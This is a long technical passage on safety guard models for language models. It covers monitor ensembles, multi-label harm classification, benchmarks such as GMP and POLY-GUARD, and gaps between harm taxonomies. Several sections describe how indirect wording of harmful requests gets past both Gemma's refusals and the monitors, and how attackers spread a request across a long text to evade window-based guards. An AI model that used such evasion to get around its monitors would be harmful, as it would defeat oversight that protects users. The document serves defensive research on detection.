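A detector adds little if it catches only requests that the model would have refused anyway. Karne's study measured how often this happens. It used 647 harmful requests from three public datasets, each in indirect, direct and blunt wordings with the same intent. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT received each version eight times, and Karne counted a request as answered if at least one response complied. The study tested seven monitors, none of which was an adapter for a single harm: four text guards, two probes on Gemma's activations, and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts.

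Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests but only 12 of the blunt ones. The monitors also caught the blunt ones most often. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of blunt requests and 15% of indirect ones. Among the indirect requests, it flagged 26% of those that Gemma refused and 4% of those that Gemma answered. All seven monitors caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones, by factors of 1.1 to 6.4.

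The most important requests are the 344 that Gemma refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. For 86% of them, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful. The best single monitor, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 191 of the 344. The table shows what each other monitor would add to gpt-oss-safeguard, with every monitor at its own 1% threshold.

| Added monitor | Blunt requests flagged | Caught alone, of 344 | Extra caught beside gpt-oss-safeguard |
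|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 99% | 167 | 45 |
| Attention probe | 99% | 85 | 37 |
| Latent Guard | 87% | 83 | 35 |
| Qwen3Guard | 99% | 99 | 32 |
| Linear probe | 94% | 74 | 24 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 94% | 23 | 9 |

The score on blunt requests barely predicts the value in the last column. Each addition also raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.7% or 1.8%. Loosening gpt-oss-safeguard's threshold until its false-alarm rate reached 1.8% would have caught 37 more requests without a second monitor, and only adding WildGuard did better than that.

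When Karne held each pair's combined false alarm rate to 1%, none of the 21 pairs beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone under the any-detector rule. The best pair missed 163 requests, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153, and all seven monitors together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' rankings worked better for one pair, which missed 133.

Karne attributes the failure to monitors missing the same kinds of request, but the stricter thresholds seem to matter more. Fifteen of the 21 pairs did miss more requests together than they would have if their misses were independent. Even if the misses had been independent, though, the best pair would have missed 149 requests, only four fewer than the single monitor. Monitors catch far fewer requests as thresholds tighten. Qwen3Guard caught 180 of the 344 when it was allowed to flag 2% of harmless prompts, and 42 when it was allowed to flag 0.5%.

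A team with one adapter per harm can measure a new adapter's value by counting the requests it catches that the model answers and the existing adapters miss. This number could vary a lot by category. Gemma answered 69% of the indirect requests about fraud and other non-violent crime but 37% of those for sexual content, which leaves more for a fraud adapter to catch. Specialized adapters may also overlap less than Karne's general monitors because each is trained on a different harm, but the shared false-alarm limit would still apply.

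Retraining one detector helped more than adding others. Karne trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each in all three wordings. At the same 1% false-alarm rate, the retrained guard caught 89% of the held-out indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%. However, its false-alarm rate on harmless questions containing violent words rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Adding harmless training examples with such words and penalizing changes to the guard's scores on harmless text lowered that rate to 4.8%, but the guard then caught fewer requests that used persuasion.

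## Content that breaks several rules at once

A post that calls for burning down immigrants' homes is both hateful and violent. Separate detectors can flag it for both, since each one gives a separate yes-or-no label. Whether the violence detector flags it depends heavily on how people labelled its training data.

**Single-label classification** gives each item exactly one category, such as "hate", "violence" or "safe", while **multi-label classification** gives a yes or no for each harm category, so an item can have several harm labels or none. With twelve harm categories, a single-label system has 13 possible answers and a multi-label system has 2¹² = 4,096. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025), which covers hate speech, notes that the larger number of possible label combinations makes small datasets even more of a problem than usual.

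Single labels are cheaper to collect, and developers still use them. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which trains guard models for text and images, assigns one of 15 harm categories to each item that isn't clearly safe.

### False "safe" examples

Suppose an annotator can choose only one label and marks the post about immigrants' homes as hate. The hate team uses it as a harmful example. The violence team also needs examples of what not to flag, and if it uses every post without a violence label, it will wrongly include this one as safe.

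*Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) calls this approach "assume negative". For one item and L categories, the loss is

−(1/L) Σ [zᵢ log fᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) log(1 − fᵢ)]

where fᵢ is the predicted probability of category i, and zᵢ is 1 if the item has that label and 0 otherwise. With the violence label missing, the violence term is −log(1 − f). If the detector correctly gives the post a 95% chance of being violent, this term is 3.0. If it wrongly gives 5%, the term is only 0.05. Training therefore pushes the detector towards the wrong answer.

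The damage depends on which labels are missing. If annotators left the violence label off a random 40% of violent posts, a well-fitted detector would learn to give clearly violent posts a score of about 0.6. It would still rank them above harmless posts, and the team could correct for this by lowering the threshold. But annotators who can choose only one label tend to choose the most obvious harm. If hate is usually more obvious than violence, posts with both will rarely have a violence label. The detector may then learn to give such posts low violence scores, and lowering the threshold won't help much if those scores are near zero.

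Missing labels could also make merged refusal adapters partly cancel each other, which otherwise seems unlikely. A violence team might train its adapter to answer normally outside its category, using prompts labelled as other harms, such as hate. If some of those prompts are also violent, the adapter learns to answer prompts that the hate adapter learns to refuse, and adding the two weakens the refusal. This follows from how such training works, but the merging experiments described earlier did not test it.

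Test sets that give each post only one label don't show when a post breaks several rules. If 30 of 100 posts labelled "hate" are also violent, a perfect violence detector flags those 30, and the test counts them all as false alarms. If a team responds by raising the detector's threshold, it will miss violent posts that it used to flag correctly.

One remedy is to leave posts with other harm labels out of the violence team's "safe" examples. The team still has to keep the harmless posts, because a detector trained only on violent examples can learn to label every post violent. Even with the harmless posts, the detector may start flagging hateful posts that aren't violent. This matters little if the system only blocks content, since it should block those posts anyway, but it makes the labels less accurate. Asking annotators to check the other teams' harmful posts for violence avoids this problem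 but requires more labelling.

### How often harms overlap

Estimates of overlap depend on how researchers chose the content and defined the labels. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) collected 97,696 posts from the social network X between October 2024 and July 2025 by searching for "election" and "2024". Language models labelled each post for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire, with a majority vote deciding each label. At least one label applied to 59.6% of the posts and at least two applied to 22.2%, so about 37% of the labelled posts had more than one.

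Most harm taxonomies would not count satire or speculation as harms, and sensationalism often overlapped with speculation. The labels are also uncertain, since the six models tested marked between 33% and 59% of posts as speculation. Using different models could have changed the overlap considerably.

Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, measured how much a single label leaves out. They labelled 3,000 posts from Mastodon, another social network, as benign, negative, spam or toxic, once with a single label per post and once with every label that applied. They marked 259 posts as toxic with single labels and 532 with full labels. Training a toxicity adapter on the single labels would therefore mean treating about half of the toxic posts as safe. Only six of the 532 had no other label.

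In the full version, 32.7% of posts had two or more labels, but some of these had only "benign" and one harm, such as a post that was enthusiastic about a television show but contained a swear word. About 18% of posts had two or more harms. The rate in ordinary traffic is probably lower, because half the sample came from posts that a language model had predicted to be harmful. In a random sample, the model predicted harm in only 16% of posts.

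### A benchmark built from overlapping harms

In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (March 2026) published a benchmark that tests whether models find every violation in a text. They removed damaged and duplicate entries from public moderation datasets, then had xAI's Grok-3 combine short texts on related topics into single texts that broke several rules. People reviewed 10% of the results. The researchers kept some texts with only one violation for variety.

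Three language models (DeepSeek-v3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o) then labelled about 5,155 texts. A text counted as simple if all three models agreed, medium if two agreed, and difficult if all three disagreed. A human expert decided the labels for the difficult texts.

The overlap test contains 1,400 of these texts, 420 safe and 980 unsafe. Of the unsafe texts, 187 have one label, 681 have two and 112 have three or more. This means 81% of the unsafe texts have several labels, but that share reflects how Dong and colleagues built the test, not how often harms overlap online. The twelve labels also vary widely in frequency. "Insult" applies to 575 texts and "drug abuse" to 34.

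### Micro-F1, macro-F1 and coverage

In terms of counts, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

**Micro-F1** adds up the counts for all labels before applying the formula, so common labels dominate. **Macro-F1** calculates a separate F1 for each label and averages the results, so every label counts equally. Here is an example with one common label and one rare one:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | F1 |
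|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common label | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Rare label | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0.29 |
| Counts added together (micro) | 92 | 12 | 18 | 0.86 |
| Average of the two scores (macro) | | | | 0.59 |

A micro-F1 of 0.86 looks good, although the system misses eight of the ten cases of the rare harm.

Dong and colleagues define **coverage** as the average share of an unsafe text's true labels that the model finds. If a text is hateful, violent and sexual and a model labels it only as hateful, its coverage for that text is one third. False alarms don't reduce coverage, so a model that gave every text all twelve labels would score 100%. Dong and colleagues therefore also report how often a model correctly labels safe texts as safe.

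### What the models missed

Dong and colleagues gave more than 20 general-purpose language models a prompt with short definitions of the twelve rules. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a micro-F1 of 0.79 and a macro-F1 of 0.54. The table shows some of the other results.

| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Coverage | Safe texts labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
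| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.95 |

A system that found exactly one correct label in every unsafe text and made no false alarms would have a coverage of 0.57 and a micro-F1 of 0.68 on this test. Most of the models in the table clearly did better, so they often found a second violation. With its reasoning mode on, however, DeepSeek-v3.1 fell to a coverage of 0.63 and a micro-F1 of 0.68, about the same as the one-label system. Adding two worked examples to the prompt made almost no difference on average across six models.

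Dong and colleagues conclude that the models catch frequent violations but overlook rare ones that occur alongside them. The numbers are consistent with this, since a model that was perfect on the seven most common labels and never used the other five would have a micro-F1 of 0.94 but a macro-F1 of only 0.58. But false alarms on rare labels can also lower macro-F1, and the averages alone can't be used to separate the two explanations. For example, a model that found all 34 drug-abuse texts but wrongly flagged 50 others would have an F1 of 0.58 for that label.

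Some of the misses are debatable. One text accuses white Americans of breeding and fighting pit bulls to make money for drugs. The reference labels are race and drug abuse, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all reported only race. But the prompt defines drug abuse as encouraging, glorifying or teaching drug use or trafficking, which the text doesn't clearly do. DeepSeek-v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 may have had an advantage, because they helped create the labels.

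Unclear definitions can lower macro-F1 in ordinary guard models too. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) tested a small LoRA classifier that covers seven harm categories. Its F1 ranged from 0.70 in the best category to 0.35 in the worst, while the F1 of the much larger Llama Guard 3 8B ranged from 0.78 to 0.38. The same three categories were among the weakest for both models, and the paper attributes this to the category definitions rather than model size.

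The developers of the models in the GMP test have since released stronger ones. A brief search in December 2026 found no GMP scores for them. The test also gave all twelve rules to one model at once, and a model used this way may stop after reporting the most obvious violation. Separate detectors can't fail this way, because each one checks every text.

Asking about one rule at a time does not guarantee good answers, though. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four models to apply separate rules about offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions. On a set of online comments, GPT-5.2 found 92% of the unsafe comments when all harms counted as one "unsafe" class, but 33% of those that broke the harmful intent rule when it judged that rule alone.

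The models also confused the rules with each other. Among user messages to chatbots that broke either the rule on intent or the rule on instructions, but not both, GPT-5.2 judged both rules correctly for 17% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 7%. For example, one user asked how to kill someone and get away with it. This message shows harmful intent but provides no instructions, yet Llama-3.1-70B flagged it under both rules. The reference labels came from formulas applied to GPT-4.1's ratings. On a sample of 200 texts, these labels matched the majority view of five people 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the rule. These were prompted models, and adapters trained on fully labelled data might distinguish the rules better.

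### Recovering the missing labels

Labelling every harm in an example is expensive, so Kou, Chen and colleagues tried to reconstruct the full labels in *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Model* (October 2025). Experts gave each of the 88,762 training examples only its most obvious label, from a list of 14 harms and "none". For the validation and test data, ten annotators chose all the labels that applied, and a majority vote decided the final labels. Two of the three datasets contain user prompts, and the third contains model responses.

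Their method, LEPL-MLL, has three stages:

1. Give every training example a score for each category, and adjust the scores so that similar examples have similar ones. If a prompt labelled "fraud" resembles many prompts labelled "privacy", its privacy score can rise.
2. Turn the scores into yes-or-no labels, called pseudo-labels. If 10% of the fully labelled validation examples involve fraud, the 10% of training examples with the highest fraud scores get that label.
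3. Train a classifier on the pseudo-labels, using information about which categories often occur together.

Kou and colleagues measured mean average precision, which is high when a detector ranks the true cases of each category above the other examples. Like macro-F1, it gives every category equal weight.

| | First set of prompts | Model responses | Second set of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEPL-MLL | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
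| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.30 | 0.27 | about 0.15 |
| DeepSeek, prompted | 0.22 | 0.22 | about 0.15 |

The comparison favors LEPL-MLL because it was trained on data from the same sources, while the prompted models were given no examples. Kou and colleagues also converted the prompted models' answers into yes-or-no labels, which removes most of the ranking information this measure uses.

A fairer comparison is with other methods trained on the same data. With RoBERTa as the base model, ordinary training scored 0.24 on the first set of prompts, the best competing method scored 0.45, and LEPL-MLL scored 0.50. The gains over ordinary training are large, but even the best method makes many errors. Kou and colleagues also ran each experiment with only one random seed.

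They also present a proof that pseudo-labels are at least as good as single labels. It uses the highest chance, ξ, that any label is wrong. The amount of training data that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to

1 / log(2 / (1 + ξ))

so more reliable labels reduce the amount needed. But the proof assumes that the pseudo-labels are at least as reliable as the single labels, which is the main thing a team would want to know. It also compares upper limits on the data needed, which don't determine which classifier will make fewer errors.

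Kou and colleagues did not test separate adapters, but a team that has them could use much of this method. The third stage needs information about all the categories together, but it added only 0.02 on the first set of prompts, compared with 0.046 for the first two stages. A team working on violence could run those first two stages for its own category if it had the other teams' harmful prompts and a small, fully labelled validation set. The main risk is in the second stage, which always labels a fixed share of examples as harmful. If violence is rarer in the training data than in the validation set, some harmless prompts will be labelled as violence, and the adapter may learn to refuse them.

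### When one correct label is enough

If the system only blocks content, one correct label is enough. Overlap helps, because a post with two harms gives the system two chances to catch it. But if the system corrects content, reports it or sends it to a specialist, a missed second label can leave harm in place. A moderator who receives a post labeled as an insult may delete it without noticing that it also contains a threat that should be reported to the police. A rewriting system that fixes only one harm per answer, like the one by Campbell and colleagues, can leave the other in the text.

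Suppose the hate detector catches 80% of posts that are both hateful and violent, and its errors are independent of the violence detector's. The table compares a violence detector trained on full labels with one that learned from single labels to ignore most of these posts.

| Share of these posts the violence detector catches | Posts blocked | Posts with both harms identified |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 64% |
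| 10% | 82% | 8% |

A team that measured only blocking would see a moderate drop and miss that the system had almost stopped identifying both harms. Tests of correction therefore need a stricter standard. In experiments with seven steering directions, Wang and colleagues had an automated grader check each response against every harm category active in the prompt and count any remaining harm against the response.

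Even for blocking, the system has to find a label that the product forbids. Separate adapters let a developer switch categories off, so a post may break both an active rule and one that is switched off. A second GMP test, with 2,000 texts, includes rules for live chat about video games that allow general insults but forbid insults about gender. If a post contains both and the system reports only the general insult, the post stays up.

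## Harms that fall between or outside the categories

Some harmful content breaks no rule that any of the adapters has learned. There are three main ways this can happen.

An **unnamed harm** belongs to no category on the list. For example, a student asks a chatbot to write an essay he will hand in as his own. None of the twelve MLCommons hazards covers cheating at school, so a team with one adapter per hazard has no adapter for this request.

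A **border harm** falls between two categories because neither definition covers it. Suppose someone asks for a message in which the sender poses as an old classmate to get a woman's home address. If the fraud team collected only schemes to get money, and the privacy team only texts that reveal personal details, neither adapter was trained on a request like this.

A **combined harm** arises from parts that would be acceptable separately. Suppose a post reads: "Dana finishes work at six and walks home through the park. Somebody should tell her what we think of her." The first sentence is ordinary and the second is merely unfriendly, but together they invite strangers to confront her.

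A team can cover a harm that no category names by adding a category, and a harm that falls on the border between categories by redrawing a definition. Neither change helps much with a harm that comes from several parts combined, because the system has to consider those parts together.

### Adding up weak signals

Suppose a privacy detector and a harassment detector each give the post about Dana a score of 0.4, and each blocks at 0.5. Neither fires. But if the scores are independent chances that the post breaks each rule, the chance that it breaks at least one is

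1 − (1 − 0.4)(1 − 0.4) = 0.64

A system that applied the same threshold to this combined score would block the post.

The independence assumption fails when both detectors react to the same clue, such as the hostile tone of the second sentence. In the extreme case, the detectors are either both right or both wrong, and the combined chance is only 0.4. If the post could break either rule but never both, the combined chance is 0.8. If both scores of 0.4 are calibrated, the true value always lies between these limits. Raw scores are often poorly calibrated, so even this range may be wrong for them.

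The formula also becomes less useful with more detectors. If twelve detectors each give a harmless question a score of 0.06, the combined score is 1 − 0.94¹² = 0.52, and the system blocks it. A team that combines scores this way therefore needs to set a new threshold by testing the combined score on harmless prompts.

Even a correct combined score measures only the chance that a post breaks an existing rule. If the post about Dana breaks neither rule as written, two accurate detectors might each give it 0.02. The combined score would then be about 0.04, and the post would stay up. Catching it requires a detector trained on examples of the combination.

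Merged refusal adapters add up weak signals, which can catch a combined harm but can also cause false refusals, as in the earlier two-adapter example. A router that picks a single adapter ignores the other adapter's signal.

The parts of a combined harm may also be far apart. *HALOGUARD 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model from the company Astroware, describes attackers who spread a request through a long text so that each region looks safe. The guard can split such a text into overlapping windows, and the system flags the whole text if any window looks unsafe. With windows of 1,024 tokens that advance by 512, two parts of a request always share a window if they fit within 512 tokens, but never do if they are more than 1,024 tokens apart. The report also notes that a safe prompt can become unsafe when combined with a retrieved document, a tool's output or several turns of conversation.

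### Where border cases get lost

Developers often remove ambiguous examples from their data. For *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of prompts and responses about finance, medicine and law. Three language models assigned each item to one of 13 harm categories or to "unharmful", and the researchers kept an item only if at least two models chose the same label. If the three models chose violence, harassment and hate speech respectively, the researchers discarded the item, even though all three models considered it harmful.

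This rule removed 4.8% of the generated items about the three fields. That figure seems to include items that one model labeled harmless and the other two put in different harm categories, so the share that all three labeled unsafe is probably smaller.

The rule keeps some border cases. If the models choose between only two labels, three votes always produce a majority, so the item stays in the data. If three labels are equally likely and the votes are independent, all three votes differ with probability 3!/3³ = 2/9, or about 22%. The rule therefore mostly removes items that could belong to three or more categories, or to two categories and "unharmful". Each item that stays gets only one label, even if it fits more than one category.

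The resulting guard, ExpGuard, only labels content as safe or unsafe, so its training didn't require agreement on the category. A team with separate adapters could keep such items under a label like "harmful, category unclear" and use them to train a general adapter. It should also keep some for testing. ExpGuard's test set probably lacks these items too, because the same three models did its initial labelling. A system could therefore score well on that test set but miss these items in use.

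Other developers also favor clear cases. For its guard model *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), Alibaba relabelled public datasets under one taxonomy and removed some of the items whose labels flipped between safe and unsafe. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) trained a guard to apply written policies, but used only policies clear enough for different readers to apply the same way. These choices make the labels more consistent but leave the guards with fewer ambiguous examples to learn from.

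A guard can also miss a harmful text that falls between categories because of how it applies its threshold. YuFeng-XGuard picks the most likely category and blocks the text only if that category's probability reaches a threshold. Suppose it gives a text a probability of 0.40 for fraud, 0.35 for privacy and 0.25 for safe. At a threshold of 0.5, which the developers used for prompts, the text passes, even though the harmful categories have a total probability of 0.75. Adding up the probabilities of all the harmful categories before applying the threshold would fix this.

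### One harm in several taxonomies

Whether a harm is unnamed or on a border depends on the taxonomy. Medical advice from an unqualified source is a good example:

| Taxonomy | Where medical advice belongs |
|---|---|
| MLCommons | Specialized advice, but acceptable with a disclaimer |
| ExpGuard | Unqualified professional advice |
| YuFeng-XGuard | Either "physical health" or "medicine", which is a type of inappropriate suggestion |
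| HaloGuard | Regulated professional advice, in the same group as illegal drugs and weapons |
| CoPE's training areas | None of the seven |

YuFeng-XGuard's "physical health" category includes unsafe and unverified medical advice, while "medicine" covers diagnoses and treatment plans from unqualified sources. A bad treatment plan fits both, so the model could easily split probability between them.

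Combining adapters from different developers can create gaps that neither developer would notice. Suppose a team uses a hate adapter trained on MLCommons labels and HaloGuard for everything else. A post insulting nurses would pass both. The MLCommons definition of hate doesn't cover insults about a person's profession. HaloGuard is designed to detect requests for harmful help, and its developers deliberately leave out insults that contain no request. A third taxonomy, YuFeng-XGuard's, does have a category for abusive language.

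Taxonomies also differ on whether something is harmful at all. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors on English benchmarks and concluded that 51.5% were mistakes in the benchmark labels. For example, one benchmark labels a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful, while HaloGuard's rules treat it as a language exercise. But the developers judged these cases by their own rules, so some of the "mistakes" may be differences in policy.

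### How uneven the coverage is

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison of guards across categories. The researchers extracted more than 400 risk categories from over 150 policy documents, including platform rules, regulations and professional guidelines. They used language models with weak safety training to write texts that broke specific rules, then generated a safe version of each text on the same topic. They tested 19 guards on both the safe and unsafe texts.

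On Instagram's rules, the guards had an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Some of this difference may reflect policy rather than detection ability. A platform may forbid users from misrepresenting who they are, while the developers of a chatbot guard have no reason to treat this as harmful.

Across social media as a whole, precision averaged 0.701 and recall 0.479. A single guard with these figures would miss 52% of the unsafe texts and, because the test has equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, wrongly flag about 20% of the safe ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that guards tend to limit false alarms by letting more harms through.

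That conclusion doesn't apply to all the guards. The averages include several that flagged almost nothing, such as the first version of MD-Judge, which caught about 1% of unsafe social media texts. WildGuard caught 85% to 88% of them. Its F1 score for messaging and posting platforms implies that it wrongly flagged about 39% of the safe texts, so its main problem was false alarms. Those safe texts were deliberately similar to unsafe ones, so the false alarm rate for ordinary posts is probably much lower.

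The benchmark results also suggest that a guard can get worse at detecting some harms as it covers more categories. Between the first and fourth versions of Meta's Llama Guard, average F1 on 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and the score for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. The score for hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4. On rules drawn from the GDPR, the European data protection law, F1 fell from 0.644 in version 2 to 0.060 in version 4. These versions differ in their base models and training data, so the losses are not evidence that the categories interfered with one another, but they do show that a guard can improve on one list of harms while getting much worse on another.

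Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*, studied a harm that guards leave out. Their method breaks a topic into detailed subtopics, searches for published work on each, and generates queries about the groups of people involved. They ran queries on medical advice and self-harm through three unnamed guards. The table shows the share of queries that each guard classified as safe.

| | Medical advice | Self-harm |
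|---|---|---|
| Guard A | 78.81% | 72.95% |
| Guard B | 81.41% | 56.35% |
| Guard C | 50.19% | 47.13% |

Rashid and colleagues note that these guards have no specific category for medical advice. The missing category could explain much of the 25-point difference for Guard B, but the other two guards did almost as badly on self-harm.

The 81.41% figure is also not a clear measure of failure. Rashid and colleagues call the queries unsafe, but the human reviewers checked only that they were relevant to medical advice. By the study's own definition, the harm is an answer that gives medical advice without an adequate disclosure. Letting a query through and answering it carefully may therefore be right, and blocking it could be over-refusal.

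Running the guards on the answers would have been a fairer test, but Rashid and colleagues did this only for self-harm. The guards flagged between 0.56% and 4.21% of those answers, while a language model used as a grader rated 10% to 25% of them unsafe, depending on which model had written them. Human reviewers agreed with about 91% of the grader's ratings in a sample covering both topics. But some of the difference comes from the definitions, because the grader could mark an answer as risky for failing to offer help resources, while guards usually look for harmful content.

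### A general adapter as a fallback

The most direct remedy is to add an adapter trained on all kinds of harm, which might catch what the others miss. Choi and colleagues found some support for this when they retrained ExpGuard without its examples from finance, medicine and law, leaving only general conversations and safety data. Its F1 on prompts from those three fields fell from 93.3 to 85.3, but its F1 on responses fell only from 92.7 to 92.0. The general data therefore covered much of the specialized harm, although some of that data may have concerned money or health.

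A fallback needs training on a broad range of harms. Three older moderation tools, Detoxify, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service, all scored below 1 on the same test. One prompt in the dataset asks how to hide high "haircuts" in asset evaluations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding it can mislead investors. The prompt contains no abusive language for a toxicity detector to find.

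Merging a fallback adapter with the others brings interference back. If it is the fourth adapter, it adds B₄A₄h to the layer's output for every prompt. A fraud adapter may only slightly affect hateful prompts, but a fallback has to respond strongly to all kinds of harm, including those that already have an adapter. This extra output will usually strengthen correct refusals, but it also makes over-refusal more likely.

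Running the fallback as a separate detector avoids mixing the weights but adds false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, and 100 of those fall outside the existing categories. A fallback that catches 60% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would catch 60 more harmful prompts but add up to 990 false alarms. It may also catch some harms that the category detectors miss, and they may already block some of the harmless prompts it flags. Keeping the total number of false alarms fixed would again require stricter thresholds for the other detectors.

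A router could use the fallback only when no category adapter fits. This limits both problems, but the router then has to recognize an unfamiliar harm as harmful. If it labels the prompt "no harm", the fallback never runs.

### Finer subcategories and harmless near misses

Another remedy is to make the list of harms much more detailed. HaloGuard's developers wrote 46 policies, 29 for harmful content and 17 for ordinary harmless content, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they generated harmless prompts with the same topic and similar vocabulary. A request for help with arson, for example, has a counterpart about fire investigation that also mentions accelerants. Training on both teaches the guard to classify prompts by harmful intent instead of alarming words. Of the 1.26 million training and test examples, 35% are harmful and 48% are harmless counterparts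 of this kind.

The subcategories serve mainly to organize the data. The guard generates one of 75 labels, which it then reduces to safe or unsafe. The smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, compared with 87.0 for the best competing open guard. The main results don't separate the effect of the subcategories from the effects of the large dataset and the near misses.

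More subcategories require more data. *HALOGUARD 1.0* acknowledges that some subcategories may have too few examples and that the boundaries between them may be inconsistent. Translation makes the shortage worse, because the 779,141 translated examples in the training and evaluation data are spread over 46 languages, leaving fewer than six per combination of subcategory and language. In a multilingual test, the smaller guard wrongly flagged 22.1% of safe prompts in English, 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian languages. *HALOGUARD 1.0* attributes the two higher rates to thin coverage of those languages.

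Finer subcategories help most with harms that fall between categories, because whoever writes the subcategories has to decide where each boundary lies. They help less with harms that no category names, since somebody still has to think of each one. HaloGuard's own list includes a catch-all policy for general harm.

### Guards that read a written policy

CoPE is a LoRA adapter on Google's Gemma 2 9B that reads a policy and a text, then outputs 1 if the text breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Because the policy is an input, CoPE needs no fixed list of categories when it runs. During training, the same text often appeared with different policies and opposite labels, so the adapter could succeed only by reading the policy. A team that discovers a gap can write a new rule and use it immediately, without training another adapter.

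Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE, only in English, on new versions of policies in seven areas. Its F1 was 91% for hate speech, 88% for self-harm and 73% for harassment, compared with 87%, 88% and 30% for GPT-4o. But its training data covered all seven areas, so these results don't show how well it would handle a new kind of harm. The training policies also left out questions about whether a claim is true or what its author intended, which matter for misinformation and fraud.

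CoPE checks one policy at a time, so checking twelve policies takes twelve runs. A single policy covering all twelve would be faster but much longer, and it wouldn't show which rule the text broke.

YuFeng-XGuard has a built-in taxonomy, and its larger version also accepts new or changed rules with each input. On a test with new rules for online shopping, it had a precision of 0.99, a recall of 0.84 and an F1 of 0.91. When the rules widened or narrowed an existing category, its precision was only 0.65, so about a third of the texts it flagged were acceptable under the changed rule. The model may still be applying the definition it learned in training. This is a serious weakness for harms on the border between categories, because the usual fix is to change an existing definition slightly.

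Written policies still can't cover a gap until someone notices it. Rules for combined harms are also hard to word so that different readers apply them the same way.

### Relying on the base model

The easiest remedy is to leave unfamiliar harms to the base model, which often has safety training of its own. But its protection is uneven. Rashid and colleagues tested four leading language models, identified only by letters. Between 27% and 32% of the answers to their medical queries contained no disclosure, and between 10% and 25% of the answers on self-harm were unsafe. Model C had the lowest failure rate on self-harm but the second highest on medical advice, so a model that handles one harm well won't necessarily handle another well. The medical test was also lenient, since an answer with a disclaimer counted as a success even if it recommended a specific dose.

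Adapters can also weaken the refusals the team relies on, as they did in the routing experiment by Lovett and colleagues. The team can check for this by running harmful prompts from outside its categories through both the base model and the combined system. If the base model refuses a prompt that the combined system answers, the adapters have created a coverage gap.
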